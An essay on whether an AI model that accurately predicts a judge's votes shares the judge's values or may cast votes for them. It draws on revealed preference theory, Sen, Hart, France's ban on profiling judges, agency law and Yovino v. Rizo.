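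## Whether an accurate model is aligned with the person and may decide for them

Suppose a model predicted every one of Clarence Thomas's votes for ten terms in a row. That would settle most arguments about its accuracy, but not whether it shares Thomas's values or only matches his choices. Even if it does share them, we would still have to ask whether it may cast his vote.

AI researchers would call the first question one of alignment, which means making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Many of them treat a person's choices as a good enough substitute for the person's values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on the subject and found that most don't define values and rely instead on preferences, often a choice between two answers. The sample probably overstates how common this is, because they drew it from papers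 that cite four influential works, which mostly concern training AI on people's preferences.

### The case for going by choices

*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes a theory in economics that preferences "are just patterns in choice-behavior". The theory goes back to 1938, when Paul Samuelson wanted to free economics from quantities that nobody could observe, such as the satisfaction a buyer gets from a purchase. He relied instead on a rule that choices must be consistent. If you choose an apple when you could have had a pear, you shouldn't choose the pear another time when you could have had the apple.

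Later economists showed that choices that satisfy a stricter version of this rule always fit some utility function, a formula that scores each option so that the person picks the one with the highest score. By 1967 they could build such a function from a finite list of choices and use it to predict choices they hadn't observed.

A stand-in for a justice does much the same with votes, and on this view it has nothing else to capture. If two models would produce the same vote in every possible case, the parties have little reason to care which one better describes the justice's inner life. Votes are also public, and how a justice describes his or her own values may be self-serving.

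Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, argues that economists can keep a mainly behavioural idea of preference. Beck discusses an example from Thoma's later work, in which a woman drinks coffee on an ordinary day because she likes the taste, and tea the next day to stay calm for a meeting. To fit both choices, an economist has to attribute to her a preference for coffee on ordinary days and tea before meetings. She probably never formed such a detailed preference, so it makes sense to read it as a summary of what she does. Similarly, nobody has to believe that Thomas has an ideal point in his head.

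Beck thinks the theory fails for two reasons. First, choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado, an observer who concludes that he likes wasabi will predict his next meal badly. Second, a pattern of choices can't explain the choices in it. Saying that a justice voted to reverse because she prefers reversing would only repeat that she voted to reverse.

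Thoma answers the first point by describing the options as the person saw them, so that Sam chose what he took to be avocado. She accepts that this brings in some facts about the mind, but only in the description of the options. That seems a fair defence of the economics. For a stand-in, though, somebody has to find out how the justice saw each case, and a table of votes doesn't contain that information.

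In practice, AI researchers loosen the theory to allow for mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common way of doing so, called Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of a choice proportional to e^(β*U*), where *U* is the choice's expected value to the person and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. For a vote, this gives

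P(reverse) = 1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)),

where *d* is how much more the justice values reversing than affirming. If *d* is 1 and β is 2, the probability is 0.88. It is also 0.88 if *d* is 2 and β is 1, so a careful justice with a mild preference looks the same as an erratic one with a strong preference. The formula also treats every departure from the person's preferences as a random slip, which leaves no room for a justice who departs from them on purpose.

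### Choices that a person would not stand by

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made the best-known case against inferring people's values from their choices in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools". In a passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he objects that economists assign a person a single preference ordering and expect it to reflect the person's interests, represent their welfare, summarize their view of what should be done, and describe what they actually do. He doubts that one ordering can do all of this, and writes that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

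The gap between them is widest in what Sen calls commitment, when someone knowingly chooses an act that leaves them worse off than an available alternative. A judge may feel sorry for a tenant and still rule for the landlord because the lease is clear. Her ruling reflects her commitment to the law, but her sympathy for the tenant is also part of what she values.

According to *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), Sen thought that "we need to consider rankings of preference rankings" to express moral judgments. The judge might rank outcomes one way by sympathy and another way by law, and place the legal ranking above the sympathetic one. Suppose she follows the law in 95 cases out of 100 and gives way to sympathy in five. A model fitted to all 100 votes learns a mixture of the two rankings. If the model were also given her preference for the legal ranking, it would treat the five votes as lapses,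 but it would then match her record less well.

People also disown particular decisions. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), Justice Lewis Powell gave the fifth vote to uphold a Georgia law against sodomy. In 1990, after retiring, he told law students that he had probably made a mistake. He later told his biographer that he would also change his vote in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), another 5–4 decision. His opinion for the Court in that case rejected a challenge to the death penalty based on evidence of racial bias. A model trained on Powell's record would learn from both votes as if he still stood by them.

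Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain why such regrets are possible. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and may construct them differently when they think again. They propose a description of decisions in three stages:

1. The person evaluates the options separately by each value that seems relevant, such as fairness or honesty.
2. The person weighs these evaluations against one another, if they can be compared at all. The weights may depend on the situation.
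3. The person decides on the basis of the result.

Suppose a judge thinks the wording of a statute favours reversing by two points, while precedent favours affirming by one and fairness favours affirming by two. In a commercial dispute she gives wording double weight, so the total is 4 − 1 − 2 = 1 and she reverses. In a death-penalty case with the same evaluations she gives fairness double weight, so the total is 2 − 1 − 4 = −3 and she affirms. A model with fixed weights would predict the same vote in both cases, so it has to treat one of her votes as a mistake. A model that learns separate weights for each kind of case can predict both votes, but those weights don't show how she would weigh the same values in an immigration case. Her reasons for the weights would help more with that prediction than another hundred commercial disputes.

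Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest separating values from mistakes by assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. This assumption might help when many sets of values fit the same record, because it rules out explanations in which a person always picks the worst option. It also gives more weight to decisions made after long deliberation. A justice's signed opinion after months of work would count for more than a midnight vote on an emergency application.

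It is harder to decide which view a model should follow when a person changes her mind. If a justice does so because she learns that a forensic test is unreliable, a model can reasonably follow the view she would have held with that information. But people also change through new commitments, gradual drift or pressure, which don't make the later view better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI system can't determine from any set of preferences which version of the person to follow. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that checking whether a system satisfies people's stated preferences doesn't show whether it respects them or shapes what they come to want. If a judge read a model's forecast of her decision before every case and gradually came to agree with it, the model's accuracy would rise even though it had learned nothing about her.

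Someone who thinks that matching choices is enough can reply that all this evidence is behaviour too, since Powell stated his regret and a judge expresses her reflection in what she writes or how she answers questions. That is true, but this reply broadens the claim from matching a person's votes to matching everything the person would say and do, including how they would respond to new arguments and which decisions they would take back. A sceptic would have little to object to in a model that passed that test. Nobody has run such a test on a model of a justice, and the accuracy figures for votes cover only a small part of it.

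### A justice who joins the majority for tactical reasons

A tactical vote is a good test of both views. A chief justice who is in the majority chooses who writes the Court's opinion. Otherwise, the most senior justice in the majority chooses. Suppose a chief justice thinks the lower court was right, but five colleagues are certain to vote to reverse. If she dissents, one of them will write a sweeping opinion. If she votes to reverse, she can write a narrow one that four of the five will accept. She values affirming at 10, a narrow reversal at 6 and a sweeping reversal at 0. Since she can't get the Court to affirm, she votes to reverse.

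A simple model that uses only the subject of the case and the direction of the lower court's ruling will count this as a vote to reverse. It will then tend to predict the same vote in a similar case where the other eight justices are split 4–4. That prediction would be wrong, because she would affirm when her vote decides the result.

Thoma's approach handles this fairly well. If the record describes a judge's choice as "a narrow reversal when the alternative is a sweeping one", it correctly shows that she prefers the narrow ruling. If it also includes cases in which she cast the deciding vote, a model can learn that she affirms when she can.

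But the justices discuss cases and cast their first votes in private. To describe her options correctly, a researcher would have to know what she expected her colleagues to do and whether she was right. She may have cast the same vote because she gave up on affirming when one of the five was open to persuasion, or because she wanted the prestige of writing the opinion and cared little about how sweeping it was.

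Copying her vote also has a problem that remains even if the model predicts it perfectly. She voted to reverse so that she could write the opinion. A stand-in that only casts votes can't write one, so a colleague would write the sweeping opinion anyway, with the stand-in's vote as a sixth in its favour. By her own values, the stand-in should affirm even though she would have reversed, so the more accurate model serves her worse in this case.

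Sometimes tactics become a habit that a whole court shares. Suppose two judges each have reservations about a ruling. Each judge's best outcome is to publish them while the other stays silent (worth 4), and the worst is to stay silent while the other publishes (worth 1). If both publish, each gets 2, and if both stay silent, each gets 3 because the court looks united. Whatever the other does, each judge does better by publishing, but they are both better off following a rule of staying silent than if both publish.

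Peacock discusses Sen's view of situations in which people satisfy their true preferences better by acting on a different, "as-if" ranking. The British judges who dropped objections to keep a decision unanimous may have been doing this. A model would represent two such judges as liking to agree. If it stood in for one of them, it would probably keep agreeing after the other retired and a habitual dissenter took the seat, when the real judge might have stopped.

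A stand-in that knew all of a judge's values would still need to know which ones to act on, because judges aren't supposed to act on all of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend aligning AI systems with the standards of a social role instead of one person's preferences. Their main example is an assistant, who helps people pursue their own aims but refuses to harm others. The standards for a judge include being impartial and deciding by law. If a justice's friendship with one of the parties would have swayed his vote, a perfectly faithful copy would reproduce the favouritism, so a copy would have to be less faithful to him to meet the standards of the role.

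### Holmes's prophecies and Hart's judge

One theory of law seems to give an accurate model authority almost automatically. In *The Path of the Law*, a lecture published in 1897, Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts, advised lawyers to look at the law as a "bad man" would, someone who doesn't care about right and wrong but wants to stay out of trouble. This man needs to know how judges will rule. Holmes concluded that the law consists of "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". If so, a model that predicts rulings perfectly seems to contain the law, and it is hard to see what a judge would add.

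The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard reply in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A lawyer advising a client can treat a rule as a prediction of what the judge will do, but the judge can't. When she punishes a thief, she takes the rule against theft as her guide and the breach of it as her reason, rather than a forecast that she will punish thieves. Hart compares an observer who notices that cars stop when a light turns red with a driver who stops because it is red. The observer may predict the traffic perfectly without treating the light as a reason to stop.

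If a judge decides to follow whatever a model predicts she will do, the model will be correct whether it predicts that she will affirm or reverse. Accuracy therefore gives her no way to choose between the two predictions.

Hart's argument is less decisive against a stand-in, because a stand-in predicts someone else. There may well be a fact about how an absent Thomas would have voted, and a model can be right or wrong about it. Judges sometimes decide cases by predicting other judges, too. When a federal case depends on a point of state law that the state's highest court hasn't settled, the judges commonly try to predict how that court would rule, because federal law requires them to apply the state's law. They explain the prediction in an opinion, and the state court can reject it in a later case. No comparable rule directs the Supreme Court to follow a prediction of an absent justice, and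 after the justice's death nobody could say that the prediction was wrong.

Holmes was telling lawyers how to serve clients, and for that they need a forecast of what the court will do. He wasn't recommending prediction to judges, and his theory suits clients much better than judges.

### What reasons do that predictions don't

Courts are expected to explain their decisions, and Stiglitz draws on several accounts of why. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that giving a reason commits a person to following it in other cases. If a judge rules for a tenant because the landlord gave less than 30 days' notice, she has to rule for the next tenant who got 29 days, even if she dislikes him. Micah Schwartzman argues that legal authorities act legitimately only if they have reasons that the people subject to their authority could in principle understand and accept. A prediction that Thomas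 has an 83 percent chance of ruling for the tenant doesn't commit anyone to a ruling in the next case, and the landlord can't dispute it by arguing about leases.

A language model can write an opinion to go with its vote, but the opinion may not affect what the model does next. To test this, researchers could give the model new cases where the rule stated in its opinion conflicts with the justice's usual leaning. If the model drops the rule whenever the two conflict, its opinions don't guide its votes.

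If the model does keep to the rule, it meets much of Schauer's demand, but it may stop being a good predictor, because real justices don't always follow their earlier reasoning. When the justice would probably have found a way around the rule, a model standing in for them has to either break its commitment or cast a vote that the justice wouldn't have cast.

### Whether predictable law is better law

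Stiglitz sees benefits in forecasts of court decisions, as long as people don't rely on them too heavily. People who know their legal obligations can comply with them, and parties who agree on the likely result can settle and save the cost of a trial. Philosophers as different as Hart, Lon Fuller and Joseph Raz thought that law should guide conduct, which it can do only if people know in advance what it requires.

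Accurate forecasts can do harm by keeping cases out of court. Suppose 20 people a year would challenge an outdated rule, each with an independent 5 percent chance of overturning it. The chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If accurate forecasts persuade 15 of them to settle, the chance falls to 23 percent. Each of the 15 made a sensible decision, but together they keep the rule in place longer, on average.

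*Brown v. Board of Education* is the famous example of a case that a model might have discouraged, but Stiglitz thinks small cases matter more in total. Courts mostly adapt the law by distinguishing a new case from an old one, often without anybody outside the field noticing. Settlements also leave less precedent to guide others, because the court writes no opinion. Stiglitz cites research by Samuel Issacharoff and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, who found that state courts were deciding fewer cases about electronic consumer contracts than before, which left that area of law less developed.

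This research shows that law can stagnate when courts decide fewer cases, but it doesn't show that forecasts cause the decline in cases. The effect might also limit itself, because with fewer opinions to learn from, models would get worse, people would misjudge their chances more often, and more cases would go to trial again. Stiglitz raises this possibility but doesn't assume that the resulting balance would be healthy.

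He explicitly leaves aside AI judges, but his concern applies even more strongly to them. A stand-in that votes by the old pattern does so in every case, including those that people brought despite the forecasts.

Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie are much more enthusiastic about prediction. Their book *The Legal Singularity* (2023) argues that AI can make law "radically better". Torres (2026), in *Data-Driven Decisions in the Courtroom (with Benjamin Alarie)*, describes the "legal singularity" as the point where the results of legal disputes become almost perfectly predictable. Blue J's *The Legal Singularity (Ch. 9)* describes Aidid and Alarie's goal as law that is fully comprehensive and predictable. Alarie has a commercial interest in the idea because he is chief executive of Blue J, which sells AI tools for tax questions.

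Software that predicts legal outcomes would appeal to someone who has a tax problem and can't afford a lawyer. In 2019, Blue J's software asked users 15 to 30 questions about their dispute and predicted the result, with about 90 percent accuracy according to Alarie. That figure isn't comparable with the accuracy of predictions of Supreme Court votes, because most tax disputes are presumably much less contested than the cases the justices choose.

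Alarie also expects prediction to expose faults in the law. In an interview with Strom (2019), *Keep Judges and Lawyers Out of Legal Predictions, Tech CEO Says*, he compared this to waking up with a hangover after a party and seeing the state of the house. This suggests a partial answer to Stiglitz. If forecasts showed that a certain group of people nearly always loses, a legislature could change the law without waiting for one of them to win in court. But the legislature would have to be willing, and the families in *Brown* went to court because their state legislatures were unwilling to change the law.

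Alarie's enthusiasm doesn't extend to stand-ins for particular judges. He told Strom that he keeps individual judges' tendencies out of his company's models, even though including them might make the predictions slightly more accurate. The legal system, he said, "is supposed to operate the same for everybody regardless of the judge you get". On this view, the differences between judges are a defect, and a model of Thomas would preserve what Alarie hopes will disappear from the law.

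Justice Sonia Sotomayor worries about predictability for a different reason. At the University of Alabama School of Law in April 2026, she said that successful AI forecasts show the justices to be "way too predictable", and perhaps too closed to new ideas. The Washington Examiner reports that she had heard about the forecasts from a colleague and didn't name a model. She urged the students not to graduate without learning to use AI as a tool, but also said that it could perpetuate "the very best in us and the very worst in us", because everything it learns comes from people.

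The evidence for her conclusion is weaker than the remark suggests. The newspaper illustrates the remark with the random forest of Katz and colleagues, which did only about six percentage points better on votes than a rule that ignored the individual justices and the case, so most of its success isn't evidence of closed minds. Newer models do better, but they rely partly on the justices' questions at oral argument, and the briefs may already have persuaded a justice who asks hostile questions. Her worry would be better founded if models predicted votes accurately before the justices had read anything. It applies more directly to a stand-in, which can respond to a new idea only in ways it learned from old cases.

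### France's ban on profiling judges

France has made it a crime to do much of what forecasters do in the United States. Since March 2019, Article L111-13 of its code on the organisation of the courts has forbidden anyone to reuse the names of judges and court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their real or supposed professional practices. According to Zambrano, the penalty is up to five years in prison and a fine of up to €300,000.

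France was about to publish court decisions online in large numbers, which would have made profiling much easier. The country's Constitutional Council, which reviews new laws, upheld the ban that month. It accepted that profiling could lead to pressure on judges, or to parties choosing a court based on who sits there. Alarie saw the ban as a sign that judges didn't want analytics companies poring over their work.

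Both dangers are real, but the ban on published comparisons also keeps useful information from the public. Strom mentions the argument that judges who can see how they compare with their colleagues will move towards the average and become less biased. A parent in a custody dispute has an interest in knowing whether the result depends on the judge. Richer litigants can still pay experienced local lawyers who know the judges' habits, so the ban may leave ordinary people at a greater disadvantage.

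Zambrano's study of custody rulings shows how hard it is to keep judges anonymous. To keep real names away from the results, he separated the parts of each document that named the judge from the parts that gave the result, and replaced the names with French words such as "Anatole" and "Babiche". But the article also lists each judge's city, years of service and number of cases, so a local lawyer could probably identify some of them.

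Stiglitz suggests that courts could limit prediction more gently by controlling what they publish. American appeals courts usually decide cases in panels of three judges. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, tells the parties who is on the panel about two months before the hearing, while some other courts tell them only that morning. Naming the panel late gives the parties less time to use a forecast, but it doesn't reduce the record that a model of a judge can learn from. Courts could reduce that record by issuing unsigned opinions or by not publishing dissents, as several European courts do. But this would also make individual judges less accountable, which seems a lot to give up to make them harder to predict.

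A model built from published rulings to stand in for a named French judge would appear to fall within the ban. But because the ban concerns names, a court might not break it by adopting a model trained on thousands of anonymous rulings, even though a machine would then be deciding people's cases. Settling whether any such machine may decide cases requires a rule about authority as well as a rule about data.

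### What the law of agency requires

Under the law of agency, one person (the principal) can authorize another (the agent) to decide for them. If you ask a friend to sell your car for at least $5,000, your friend can bind you to a sale at $5,500. Your friend can't normally bind you to a sale at $3,000, or to the sale of your house, even if you would have been happy with either. Your friend's authority comes from what you agreed to, and skill at guessing your wishes doesn't extend it.

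An agent also has to follow the principal's instructions as they change, report back, and put the principal's interests first. The principal can dismiss the agent at any time, but may have to pay compensation for ending the arrangement early. American law treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, so a program can't be an agent in the legal sense. These conditions are still a good test for a stand-in, because they make it safe to let another person act in your name.

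A model has no authority to decide for a person who never approved it. Anyone can build a model of Thomas from the public record, but that doesn't give them the right to act for him. The law lets a principal approve an unauthorised act afterwards if the principal knows the important facts. If Thomas read a model's proposed vote, checked the reasoning and adopted it, the vote would be valid and the decision would be his own. Justices already work this way with law clerks, who draft many of the opinions that the justices sign.

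A subtler problem arises when a person approves a model but can't correct it later. Suppose you authorise a model to manage your savings, and it starts to take more risk than you like. If you can't tell it to stop, your original consent no longer protects you. Somebody else may also control the model. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz warned that personalised AI advisers could help powerful actors to manipulate the people they advise. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that a proper design, if honoured, should rule out interference by third parties. That is reassuring only if the user can check that the company has honoured it. A company that updates its stand-ins could change the decisions made for thousands of people at once, and each of them might believe the new decisions reflect their own judgment.

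An agent's authority usually ends when the person who granted it can no longer make decisions, but most legal systems let people sign a document that keeps it in force, such as a durable power of attorney. A patient could sign a similar document asking doctors to follow a preference predictor. Because the decision concerns the patient's own body, this permission seems a good reason to respect the model's answer, and it is a much better reason than the model's probable accuracy. But an unconscious patient can't correct or dismiss the model, so a sensible document would name someone who can and specify which decisions the model may make.

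Even a durable power of attorney ends when the person dies. An executor then carries out the person's will, but a will mostly disposes of property and can't keep the person's job going. A model used after the person dies therefore needs authority from another source, and whoever grants that authority becomes responsible for what the model does.

A more basic obstacle for judges is that they can't delegate their votes. You can authorise someone to sell your car because you own it, but a justice doesn't own their vote, which decides other people's cases. Neither nomination by the president nor confirmation by the Senate gives a justice the power to appoint a deputy. If Thomas signed a document allowing a perfect model of himself to vote in his absence, the document would have no effect. The same would be true if he named a colleague who agreed with him about everything.

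The Supreme Court ruled on a closely related question in *Yovino v. Rizo* (2019). Stephen Reinhardt, a federal appeals judge, had voted in an equal pay case and written the majority opinion, but he died 11 days before his court released it. The appeals court counted his vote anyway, because the voting was complete and the opinion was final. The Supreme Court set the ruling aside. It explained that judges may change their minds until a decision is released, and that federal judges hold office "for life, not for eternity". Reinhardt's vote didn't count even though everybody knew how he had voted and why, so a model's prediction of a dead judge's vote would have a weaker claim to be counted.
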